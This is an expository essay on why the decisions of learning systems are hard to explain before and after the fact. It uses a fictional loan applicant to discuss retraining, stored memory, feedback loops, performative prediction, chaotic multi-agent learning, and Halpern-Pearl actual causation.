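# Explaining the decisions of learning systems before and after the fact, and why neither makes outcomes easy to trace

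## Explaining a decision before it is made and after it

Someone who knows a computer system can explain in advance how it reaches decisions, and someone who already has a decision can try to reconstruct how the system reached it. Lawyers and philosophers call the first explanation ex ante and the second ex post. Neither is especially hard to give when a programmer wrote the system's rules by hand. But many systems now learn their rules from data, and some keep changing while people use them, which makes both kinds of explanation harder to give.

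In a fictional example, a woman asks an online lender in March about borrowing $10,000. She earns $48,000 a year and spends 30 per cent of it on existing debts. A model will score her application without a loan officer reading it, and the lender will approve any score of 45 or more. Before applying, she wants to know how the model will treat her application. In May she applies, the lender refuses, and she wants to know why. The arithmetic in this example is far simpler than in real credit scoring, but the difficulties of explaining the decision are the same.

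### Two kinds of explanation at two moments

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew up a grid for requests like hers. They needed it for a dispute over European data protection law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists as an issue, but the grid can be understood without knowing the law.

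The grid combines two distinctions, what an explanation is about and whether it is given before or after the decision. An explanation of system functionality covers the system's purpose, expected consequences and general logic, such as the types of data it uses or the categories in its decision tree. An explanation of a specific decision covers the reasons and circumstances of one case, such as how much weight each item of data had. Wachter and colleagues used credit scoring as their example, so the woman's case fits the grid with little adjustment.

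| | System functionality | Specific decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (March) | What data the model uses, what the score is for, how it affects the interest rate | Nothing, unless the model is simple and the lender discloses it in full |
| Ex post (May) | The same general account | Her own score, the data that counted in her case and their weights |

The top right cell is the contentious one. Wachter and colleagues hold that an ex ante explanation can "logically" address only system functionality, because nobody can know the rationale of a decision before it is made. But they go on to allow that predicting the rationale of a specific decision is possible in principle if the model is simple or linear and the provider discloses it in full.

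Suppose the lender uses such a model in March and publishes it:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 0.8 × debt share (in per cent)

The woman can calculate her score herself and know the rationale for the lender's decision before the lender makes it. Her score is 50 + 24 − 24 = 50, which is above the threshold of 45. Her income raises the score by exactly as much as her debts lower it.

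This exception weakens the general claim more than its brief treatment suggests. If logic prevented a rationale from preceding its decision, no amount of simplicity or disclosure would help. So in the ordinary case, something else must keep her from knowing the rationale in advance: the complexity of the model, the lender's secrecy, or some fact that is not yet available in March.

### How a model comes by its rules

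Nobody chooses the 0.5 and the 0.8 in a learned model. The lender starts with records of past loans, which show what it knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid. A training program begins with more or less arbitrary weights, uses them to predict the outcome of each past loan, compares the predictions with what happened, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, until further shifts stop helping. The final weights are the rules, and different records would have led to different weights.

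A person can still understand the result of a model with two inputs, but commercial models are seldom that small, and lenders have a reason to use larger ones. The *2025 Access to Credit Report* from Upstart, an American company whose models underwrite loans, compares the company's model with a more traditional one that has seven inputs. In simulated decisions for everyone who applied through Upstart's platform in 2025, the company's model approved 41 per cent more applicants. Upstart built the benchmark itself and has an interest in the outcome, but the comparison still shows that two models can reach different decisions about many of the same applicants.

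Deep neural networks are at the far end. They pass inputs through many layers of simple units joined by a very large number of adjustable weights, and no single weight stands for anything like a lending policy. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, contrast these networks with older programs, whose developers set every rule and weight in advance. Neither the developer nor the operator of a network knows beforehand which rules it will apply to unforeseen information, so, they write, both "ex ante predictions and ex post assessments" of its operations "will be difficult to formulate precisely".

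Their sentence states the whole problem compactly, though they go on to argue that people hold machines to a standard of transparency that human deciders also fail to meet (a view that Günther and Kasirzadeh reject in *Algorithmic and human decision making*). It also describes opacity, and would apply equally to a network that never changed after training. Change is a further difficulty, and either can occur without the other. A lender could adjust a two-line scorecard every week, or leave an unreadable network alone for years. Tom Mutton mentioned both when he listed the risks of artificial intelligence in finance for a committee of the UK Parliament, first citing the complexity and opacity of some models and then the fact that they are "very dynamic".

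### The reply from determinism

Opacity alone did not impress Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, a reply to Wachter and colleagues from later in 2017. Chance may play a part in building a model, they point out, but the finished model is generally deterministic: the same input to the same model gives the same output, "unless the model changes". In symbols, with x for the application and θ for the weights that training has settled on,

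score = f(x; θ).

Anyone who knows f, θ and x can calculate the score. The same rules decide every case, with none added for an individual applicant. So for many systems, in their words, "a complete system-level explanation tells you everything about specific cases", and the distinction between the two columns of the grid disappears.

On their account, the distinction between the rows then fails too. The lender can run an application through the model, look at the score and what went into it, and only then issue a decision. It can therefore explain a specific decision before making it. The woman could in theory run the model herself, since she has her own data, but she would probably need the whole model, and the lender might claim it is a trade secret.

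Selbst and Powles concede that someone may find a use for models with randomised outputs, though they think little would be lost, because there are no reasons behind a random final step to explain. They also accept that a rough account of functionality may be inadequate for some people. A lender might test its model from outside and report how much each type of data matters on average. A typical applicant would learn a good deal from this, but an unusual one would learn nothing. In a footnote, they grant that machine-learning systems as then built were often not explainable from either standpoint. They claim only that someone who can explain the system can also explain the individual case.

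For a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change, Selbst and Powles have the stronger argument. The exception that Wachter and colleagues make for simple models is a narrower version of the same point. But Selbst and Powles's argument depends on the model not changing, and their article does not pursue what happens when it does.

Return to the loan. In April the lender retrains its model on the latest repayments, and the weights move:

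score = 50 + 0.4 × income − 0.9 × debt share

Nothing about the woman has changed, but her score in May is 50 + 19.2 − 27 = 42.2, and the lender refuses her. The explanation she had in March was complete and accurate, but it described a different model. To forecast the May decision, she would have needed the May weights, which did not exist in March because they depended on repayments that other people had yet to make or miss. The absence of those weights supports the claim of Wachter and colleagues better than the logical argument they offered.

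Retraining also makes past decisions harder to explain. Suppose she complains in September, after two more rounds of retraining. The lender can show her how its model works today, but it used an earlier version to refuse her. *IoXT* (2026), a proposal for explaining the actions of connected devices, sets a design rule that after retraining, nobody may assume a system's current state explains a past action, so the timestamp is part of the explanation.

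A lender can make a past decision easier to explain, at least partly, by keeping a snapshot, a copy of the model with the settings, memory and inputs it had when it made the decision. In September it can then rerun the May model on the May application. Explaining a future decision is harder because no one can take a snapshot of a model that training has yet to produce. The nearest equivalent is for the lender to promise the applicant that it will judge her by the March model if she applies within sixty days. That would fully restore the argument from determinism, but the lender would have to use an out-of-date model for two months.

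How much this matters depends on how much time passes between the explanation and the decision. A monthly retraining will almost never fall between them if the applicant asks and applies within the same minute, but one almost certainly will if she asks what to do over the next year to qualify.

### Four ways a system changes

A dynamic learned system takes its rules from data and changes its behaviour in use, so it may change while someone is trying to explain it. The change can come from periodic retraining, continuous learning, stored memory, or the effect of the system's own decisions on the world. Each of these affects the formula differently.

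Companies commonly retrain their models periodically, which replaces θ. According to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*, the company updates its model throughout the year and only occasionally highlights a major release, most recently Model 25 at the end of 2025. The comparison with the seven-input model used version 25.0.1. Version numbers help because each identifies a fixed model that someone could preserve. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, includes a small simulation of how a new version can affect them. It splits a standard set of income records into two halves and trains a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) on each, with identical settings. For the same person, some of the rules about what would have changed the first tree's answer no longer held in full for the second, even though both halves came from the same dataset. One pair of trees,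 each at most three questions deep, does not show how often this happens with larger models.

Continuous learning shifts θ a little with every new record or small batch, so there may be no version to name. It also weakens a common form of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes what change in a person's data would have led to another result. After the refusal in May, the lender could truthfully tell the woman that a debt share of 26 per cent would have been enough, since 50 + 19.2 − 23.4 = 45.8. She spends the summer paying down debt and reapplies in August. By then the weight on debt has risen from 0.9 to 1.0, her score is 43.2, and the lender refuses her again. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026), an explanation that was valid when produced "can silently become invalid as the classifier evolves". Existing methods for making counterfactuals more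 robust mostly aim to keep them valid under limited noise or a single retraining. To handle a long run of small updates, a lender would have to keep regenerating or repairing the advice it had already given, which means keeping track of everyone still acting on it.

Stored memory or context leaves θ alone and changes what goes in beside the application. Imagine that the lender uses an assistant built on a language model, and that the assistant keeps notes on each customer. In March the woman mentioned in passing that she might leave her job. The note is still in the file in May, and the assistant reads it together with her form. Now

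score = f(x, m; θ),

where m is whatever the system has stored. Strictly, determinism survives, provided the note counts as part of the input. What fails is the assumption of Selbst and Powles that the applicant has the input data. She has her form; she may have no idea that the note exists. Explanations of this kind of system need a wide view of what the "input" was. *IoXT* counts the configuration and the environment as part of the state that an explanation must record, along with the model, and *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) includes information about the physical and virtual context of the process among the things a person should receive ex post.

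The remaining kind of change happens outside the system. A lender learns whether people repay only if they borrow, so its approvals help determine which records it will have for the next round of training. This is called a feedback loop. Upstart's letter to shareholders reports that at the end of 2025 the company added people who had never borrowed through it to its training data, by matching past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere. According to the letter, accuracy improved for all loans, but by more than 100 times as much for those Upstart had not previously won. The letter gives no baseline for that ratio, and some of those people had turned Upstart down rather than been refused. Even so, a gap of that size suggests that the model had been much weaker on people who had not borrowed through Upstart. Decisions can also change the applicants. If the woman takes a more expensive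 loan elsewhere after her refusal, her debt share rises, and she becomes a greater risk to the next lender.

Changes in the world do not alter a frozen model. If the lender had kept its March weights, an income of $48,000 and a debt share of 30 per cent would always score 50. But a general description of the system, such as that it approves most people on her income, could still become false once different people began to apply. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) separates the effect of changing data from the effect of retraining. The study trains one anomaly detector on an early period and applies it unchanged to every later one. It then trains four more, each on a single later period, with the same settings and preprocessing. Any change in the first detector's explanations must come from the data, and comparing them with those of the retrained detectors shows what retraining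 adds.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that most tools for producing explanations assume a model trained once and data whose distribution does not change. Research on changing data has focused mainly on detecting the change and adapting to it, and much less on explaining how and why a system's behaviour shifted.

### Predicting, reproducing and explaining

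Selbst and Powles say that determinism makes models predictable even when they are inscrutable. This is true of a frozen model, but predicting an outcome is different from reproducing or explaining it, and a lender may be able to do one without the others.

Predicting a decision means saying beforehand what the output will be, and we judge the prediction by whether it comes true. A broker who has watched hundreds of applications go through might tell the woman in May that hers will probably fail, and be right, without knowing any of the model's weights.

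Reproducing a decision means getting the same output again. The lender loads its snapshot, enters the recorded application and gets 42.2. This is called replay. Some generative models give varying answers even then, unless the snapshot also fixes the source of the variation. Replay requires careful record-keeping but no understanding of the model, so a network with a billion weights can be replayed as easily as a scorecard with two.

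Explaining a decision means identifying what was responsible for it. This is a harder test because the explanation has to be right about what would have happened otherwise. Replaying the woman's case reproduces the refusal but doesn't show why she failed in May when she would have passed in March. The natural next step is to rerun the case with one thing changed. If the lender restores the old weight on income and keeps the new one on debt, she scores 47 and passes. If it does the reverse, she scores 45.2 and also passes. She failed only because both weights changed, so if the lender told her "we now put more weight on debt", the statement would be true but misleading.

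The scorecard can at least be read directly, but an opaque model is usually explained by building a simpler model that imitates it and reading the reasons from the imitation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes these stand-ins as meant to replicate most of the original's behaviour, which may not include the disputed case. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the system computed, and the applicant cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

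A decision can sometimes be explained afterwards even if it could not have been predicted. Suppose a faulty data feed had put the woman's debts at 30 per cent of her income when the true figure was 20. A replay with the correct figure gives 51.2 and an approval. Nobody could have foreseen the fault in March, but in September it gives her a satisfactory explanation of the refusal that she can act on.

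### "Ante-hoc" and ex ante

The term "ante-hoc" is easily confused with "before the decision", because in computer science it usually describes how a model was built rather than when an applicant hears about it. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* uses the word for models that are transparent by construction and deliver their explanation along with the outcome, as opposed to post-hoc methods, which explain a black box from outside. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) applies it to models that are made explainable during training or design, and notes that authors disagree over whether these count as inherently interpretable.

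Other writers use "ante-hoc" and "ex ante" differently. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define an ante-hoc explanation only by its timing, as one that comes before the event it explains. Hatherley et al. (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, an article on medicine, write of "ex ante or intrinsic interpretability" as if the two were the same.

For the woman with the loan, explaining the decision beforehand and explaining it afterward are two different things. Both of the lender's scorecards are interpretable by design, and anyone who can multiply can follow them. But the explanation she got in March, though clear, described a model the lender would no longer be using when she applied.

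## Theory: why a learning system's decisions are hard to forecast

In March the woman could not forecast the lender's May decision because the May weights did not exist yet. The lender is better placed, since it decides when to retrain and can test a change before adopting it, but it still faces four obstacles: factors can act jointly, the system's decisions can shape the data it learns from next, other systems may be learning at the same time, and mathematicians have proved limits on what any program can work out about other programs. The last obstacle matters least for a system like the lender's, although it sounds the most serious.

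### Factors that act jointly

The woman would have passed with either of the lender's new weights alone, but she failed with both together. If the lender had tested the weights one at a time in April and noted only whether she passed, it would have concluded that neither change affected her.

This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Here the threshold causes it, because the new income weight takes 4.8 points off her score and the new debt weight takes off 3, whether or not the other changes. If the lender had recorded scores instead of verdicts, it could have forecast her final score of 42.2 exactly.

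Now suppose the lender is considering 30 changes, each of which it can make or leave out. If their effects on the score simply add up, 31 tests are enough, one with no changes and one for each change alone. If pairs of changes can also interact, but larger groups can't, the lender needs another 435 tests, one for each pair, for a total of 466. Allowing for interactions among triples adds another 4,060. If any group of changes may have an effect of its own, the lender has to test all 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion.

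How serious this problem is depends on how long each test takes. Testing a frozen model on a thousand combinations of inputs a second would cover them all in less than two weeks. If each test means retraining a model for an hour, covering them all would take more than 120,000 years.

These figures count possible interactions, most of which may have no effect. Still, a lender that has tested only single changes and pairs cannot tell from the results whether some larger group matters. It can test random combinations, but an effect that requires ten particular changes together will appear in only about one in 1,024 of them.

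Retraining can also tie factors together without anyone intending it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A training program sets all the weights together, so each weight depends on what the other inputs contribute. If the lender's data on debts became less reliable, the next round of training would probably put less weight on debt and more on income, which carries some of the same information. The principle also applies to learning settings, data selection and when training stops. If an input has been miscalibrated for years, the model has adapted to the error, so fixing the input may make the predictions worse.

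The slogan "changing anything changes everything" (CACE) is stronger than the argument behind it. Sculley and colleagues write only that the other weights "may all change", and they don't measure how often this happens or how much it matters. A change in a weight's fourth decimal place will rarely alter a decision. CACE is a good reason to retest a whole system after any change, but it can't be used to estimate how often the results will be surprising.

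### Decisions that shape later data

Sculley and colleagues also describe "analysis debt", the difficulty of predicting a model's behaviour before its release when a live system influences its own future data. The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows how this can happen.

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After ten draws the urn holds 12 balls, and the red share can be anything from 1/12 to 11/12.

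The probability of any particular order of k reds and 10 − k blacks is a product of ten fractions, one for each draw. The denominators are the numbers of balls in the urn at successive draws, which run from 2 to 11. The numerators run from 1 to k for the reds and from 1 to 10 − k for the blacks. Each order therefore has probability k!(10 − k)!/11!. There are 10!/(k!(10 − k)!) such orders, so the probability of drawing exactly k reds is 1/11 for every k from 0 to 10.

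So someone who knows the rule and the starting contents can say only that all 11 shares are equally likely. They are equally likely because of feedback. If a fair coin chose the colour of each new ball, the chance of adding no red balls in ten turns would be 1 in 1,024 instead of 1 in 11, and the red share would tend towards one half.

But the urn gets easier to forecast as it fills, because each new ball makes less difference. At the start, a forecast of the long-run red share has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 29 percentage points. If ten draws leave nine red balls out of 12, the error falls to 12 points, and after a thousand draws with about the same share it is 1.4 points. Chance in the early draws largely determines the long-run share, and anyone who has seen those draws can forecast it fairly well.

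*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to model software that sends police patrols wherever past records show the most crime. In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, A and B. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide which area to visit. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of that colour, but the area he does not visit produces no records that day.

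If the two areas have the same crime rate, this is the Pólya urn, except that on some days no ball is added. The software's long-run estimate of A's share of crime is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on how many incidents each area had on record at the start.

If the rates differ, the result is quite different. Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 per cent chance in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, he ends up going only to B. This forecast is definite, though his patrols would give a badly wrong picture of crime, since B has only 52 per cent of it. But the forecast is about a very distant future. If each area starts with a hundred recorded incidents, B would typically not reach 90 per cent of the records until there were trillions of them. A proven limit may therefore be of little use to someone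 who wants to forecast next year's patrols.

Their simulations with data from Oakland, California, converged much faster, partly because the crime rates differed more and old records dropped out. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. A fair allocation would have sent the officer to the first area on 56.7 per cent of days, but the urn converged on sending him there every day. Adding crimes that residents reported weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it. The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles were using, and found that its predictions "fluctuate wildly over different runs" even though every run started from the same historical records.

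Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy. If police go to A 90 per cent of the time, the software should discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. New records then accumulate in proportion to crime instead of patrols, and the urn settles on the true shares. This assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues admit is doubtful. Still, a designer who knows about a feedback loop can sometimes remove it, which makes the system's long-run behaviour easier to forecast.

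### When retraining settles down

Some feedback loops settle down by themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this happens. In the paper, a prediction is performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. For example, a lender that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

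Suppose the lender in such a case retrains a model that consists of a single number θ, the predicted percentage of borrowers who will default. If 6 per cent would default anyway, and each point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate by raising interest, the actual rate is 6 + 0.4θ. The lender first predicts 6 and observes 8.4. It retrains, predicts 8.4 and observes 9.36. Further retraining moves the prediction towards 10, where it stops changing because a prediction of 10 produces a default rate of 10. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It is now accurate, but its predictions have raised the default rate from 6 per cent to 10.

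In general, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss (the penalty for errors) on the data that the previous model produced:

next θ = the θ′ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ′), with z drawn from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where

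- ε is the sensitivity of the data: when the parameters change, the distribution moves by at most ε times as much;
- β is the smoothness of the loss: when the parameters or the data change, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times as much;
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, which has to be above zero (a property called strong convexity).

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2 in the example, so ε has to be below 1 for this bound to guarantee convergence. Here ε is 0.4, and the gap to 10 shrinks from 4 to 1.6 to 0.64. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of default instead, the predictions would go from 6 to 13.2 to 21.8, and the steps would keep growing until everyone defaulted.

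The urn is exactly on the boundary. When crime rates are equal, an officer who spends a share θ of his days in A can expect to find a share θ of his new incidents there, so ε is 1 and every share is stable. Chance therefore determines which share the process settles on.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Anyone who knows that rule can still forecast every step, so a system that never converges can be entirely predictable.

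The theorem's conditions are hard for a real system to meet. It assumes that D is fixed, so the same model must always produce the same data, but a recession would change the data even if the lender kept its model. The lender usually doesn't know D, so it cannot simply check whether ε is small enough. The loss of a deep network is generally not strongly convex in the network's parameters, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the framework so that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that even when every condition holds, retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit of infinitely many updates, and in practice people stop once the updates become small.

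The lender can improve its chances of convergence by also using data from earlier rounds when it retrains. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining this way converges for a broader class of problems.

### Systems that learn from one another

Two learning systems can also form a feedback loop through their effects on the world, even if their owners have never met. Sculley and colleagues give the example of stock-market models at two investment companies, where a change to one affects the trading of the other.

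Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied a much simpler case, two players learning rock–paper–scissors. Each player has a frequency for each move, which rises if the move does better than the player's average against the opponent's current mix. The model has no randomness. In the ordinary game, where a tie scores zero, the frequencies move in regular patterns and never approach the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time.

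The researchers then changed the payoffs so that one player gained from a tie and the other lost. From some starting points, learning became chaotic, which means that two runs with almost identical beginnings drew apart exponentially. With a win worth 1 and a tie worth 0.25, the fastest rate of separation they list is about 0.049 per unit of the model's time, so a small difference doubles about every 14 units. Someone who knew the starting frequencies to one part in a million could forecast for roughly 280 units before the error grew as large as the frequencies themselves. Knowing them a thousand times more precisely would add only another 140 units.

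The urn is hard to forecast because nobody knows how the future draws will turn out. With these players, the forecaster knows the complete rule and lacks only enough numerical precision. Starting points that lead to regular behaviour also lie so close to those that lead to chaos that nobody can say in advance which will follow from an arbitrary start. Even so, every path gives each player the same average payoff as the equilibrium would.

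Learning can also fail to settle in games other than rock–paper–scissors. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examined randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. Learning generally settled down when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and the players forgot the past quickly, but generally failed to settle when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) found growing evidence that chaos is "not an exception, but rather the norm" in competitive games. These results are about randomly generated games and simple learning rules, so they don't show how often commercial systems behave chaotically. Galla and Farmer's results can still help a forecaster judge when learning is unlikely to settle, even if the forecaster can't predict individual moves.

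Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, combine this with the feedback that Perdomo and colleagues studied. In their model, several forecasters predict the same outcome, as hedge funds do with prices, and their predictions jointly shift it. If their influence is fixed, the forecasters converge on a stable point if they all learn slowly enough. But in some settings, for any fixed learning speed, their behaviour becomes chaotic once their combined influence is large enough. Adding more forecasters can therefore destabilise a market even if each one learns slowly.

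The influence has to be strong, though. In the paper's numerical example, with a learning rate of 0.05, the stable point stops attracting nearby models when combined influence passes about 8.5. The simulation presented as chaotic uses 14, which means the outcome falls by 14 units for every unit the forecasters jointly predict. The proof also assumes that all forecasters start from the same model, learn at the same speed and have only two inputs.

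Averages can be forecast even when learning is chaotic. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which learners choose between two options, each of which becomes more costly as more learners choose it. Nobody can predict the learners' choices far ahead, but the paper shows how to calculate long-run averages of payoffs and costs. Some versions of the game have more than one long-run pattern, so the averages can depend on where learning began.

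Persistent randomness leads to a similar result. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that learners facing it do not converge in general. In games with a strong enough pull towards a single equilibrium, learners may repeatedly move away from it, but they always return and spend most of their time nearby. This is not guaranteed in other games.

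Averages like these would help a regulator estimate what share of applicants the lenders in a market will approve, but they are much less useful to the woman, who wants to know about one loan in May.

### Limits on what programs can work out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no program can answer it correctly in every case. His theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever.

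Suppose a checker could tell, for any lending program, whether it ever approves anyone. For any program P, we could write a lending program that runs P and, if P stops, approves the applicant. This lending program approves someone exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. It doesn't mean that nobody can predict what an AI system will do, as people sometimes assume, and many particular programs are easy to check. For example, a line of algebra shows that the lender's March scorecard could approve someone with a debt share of 60 per cent. An income of $86,000 is enough, since 50 + 43 − 48 = 45. A typical neural network that scores a form carries out a fixed number of steps and then stops. It also accepts only finitely many possible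 forms, because a computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits. In principle, someone could answer any question about its verdicts by trying every form. That might take longer than anyone has, but the obstacle would then be the number of combinations, as it was with the 30 changes, and not Rice's theorem.

The theorem is more relevant in practice to an agent that writes and runs its own programs with no set limit on time or memory, though the agent's developer can still impose one.

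In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps. A loan balance is reducible, because a formula gives the balance after 120 payments without working through the first 119. Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule is simple, but the pattern it produces looks random. The main evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible has long been that attempts to find a shortcut have failed, which is weaker support than a proof.

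Training a large model may well be irreducible in this sense. If so, anyone who wants the weights after 12 rounds has to carry out all 12. But this limits only how quickly someone can get the answer. A lender that retrains once a month, and needs an hour to do it, has time to run the next 12 rounds early, but it doesn't yet have the data for them.

### Running a copy

When the model is frozen and the input is known, we can forecast the decision despite all of these obstacles by running a copy of the model on that input. The number of possible input combinations doesn't matter, because each applicant is only one of them. Chaos doesn't matter either if the copy is exact, because two identical programs that start from the same numbers and receive the same inputs stay identical.

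But the copy's forecast wouldn't explain the decision, any more than a replay would. To find out what mattered, the lender would have to rerun the copy with different things changed, and there would again be too many combinations to try.

Forecasting with a copy also requires the future input and the future state of the system. To forecast in March what will happen in May, the lender needs the form the woman will submit, anything its assistant will have noted about her by then, and the repayment records it will use for retraining in April. Those records may depend on which applicants other lenders accept in the meantime, and the lender cannot copy their models. It can run its copy on many guesses about all this, which would give a range of likely scores.

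Even a good forecast can fail once the lender shares it. If the lender tells the woman in March that she is likely to be refused in May, she may pay off some of her debts before applying. The application she submits would then differ from the one the copy scored.

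## Theory: why a past decision is hard to attribute to its causes

Explaining a refusal after the fact requires no prediction, because the application, the model and the decision already exist. A lender that kept a snapshot of them can rerun the decision as often as it likes, which quickly answers some questions about the cause. Other questions are harder to answer, either because people mean different things by "cause" or because several accounts of what happened fit the same records.

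### The but-for test

Courts often test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it, or "but for" it. By this test, both of the lender's April changes caused the refusal, because the woman would have got her loan if the lender had undone either one.

The test breaks down when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose the lender also puts warning flags on applications: A for a missed payment in the past year, and B for an employer it cannot trace. A man applies with both flags and the lender refuses him. It might have been following either of two rules:

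- the "both" rule: refuse if A and B are both present;
- the "either" rule: refuse if at least one of them is present.

Under the "both" rule, he would have got the loan if either A or B had been absent, so each flag is a but-for cause. Under the "either" rule, he would still have been refused with only one of the flags, so neither is a but-for cause, even though nothing else caused the refusal. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, illustrates the problem with a firing squad in which two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him.

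Training data can create the same problem on a larger scale. A model might look up the 19 past borrowers most like the applicant and refuse the loan if most of them defaulted. If 17 defaulted and two repaid, changing any one record leaves at least 16 defaults and the model still refuses, so none of the 17 defaults is a but-for cause of the refusal.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. Actual causation is about the causes of a particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern and Pearl have since revised the definition, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) calls it the most influential of its kind, based on citations.

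The definition starts from structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. For the woman's application in May, with money in thousands of dollars, they could be:

debt share = 100 × yearly debt payments / income

score = 50 + 0.4 × income − 0.9 × debt share

To find out what would have happened if she had earned $54,000, we set income to 54 and calculate the rest from the equations. Her debt payments are $14,400 a year, so her debt share falls from 30 per cent to 26.7, and she passes with a score of 50 + 21.6 − 24 = 47.6. But if we changed only the income on her form and left the debt share at 30, she would score 44.6 and fail. Whether she would have passed with the higher income therefore depends on whether we include the first equation.

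Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. A set of facts caused an outcome if

- the facts and the outcome all occurred;
- some change to those facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had;
- no smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

Under the "both" rule, each flag is a cause. Under the "either" rule, the cause is the two flags together, and each flag is only part of it. Earlier versions of the definition count each flag as a cause under the "either" rule too, because they let us imagine flag B absent while testing flag A. Halpern sees an advantage in distinguishing the two situations.

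Of the 19 borrowers, 17 defaulted, and eight of those would have had to repay for the verdict to change. Every set of eight defaulters is therefore a cause, and there are 24,310 such sets. Halpern discusses an election with the same 17–2 split, where the earlier versions of the definition count each of the 17 winning votes as a cause. Neither answer is much help in deciding which record to blame.

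The order of a program's checks can matter too. Suppose the lender's program checks for flag A first, refuses if A is present, and checks for B only if A is absent. Its verdict is the same as under the "either" rule for every combination of flags. But when the man applied with both, the program never checked for B, so most people would say that only A caused the refusal. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

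The definition gives the expected answer if the equations include a variable for each check. In the man's case, the check for B did not produce a refusal. If that fact is held fixed, removing A also removes the refusal, so A is a cause. No similar step makes B a cause. Without those variables, the definition treats the two flags alike. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that their verdicts hold only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different verdicts. They think the argument should be about which model better represents the world.

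Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and makes a further attempt. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

The definition is also hard to apply in practice to a system that learns, because Halpern restricts it to models without feedback. The lender can remove the feedback by dating its variables, so that the March model affects the April records, which affect the April model. But someone then has to write an equation for how borrowers respond to the lender's decisions, and the lender usually doesn't know how they respond.

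### Looking forward and looking back

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for analysing software, distinguishes two kinds of questions about causes. Forward-looking (ex ante) questions are about how much power a factor has to affect outcomes, while backward-looking (ex post) questions are about what produced an outcome that has already occurred.

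In 1843, John Stuart Mill warned that it is much harder to work out what produced an effect than to study what a cause does. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), which cites the warning, hardly anyone has heeded it.

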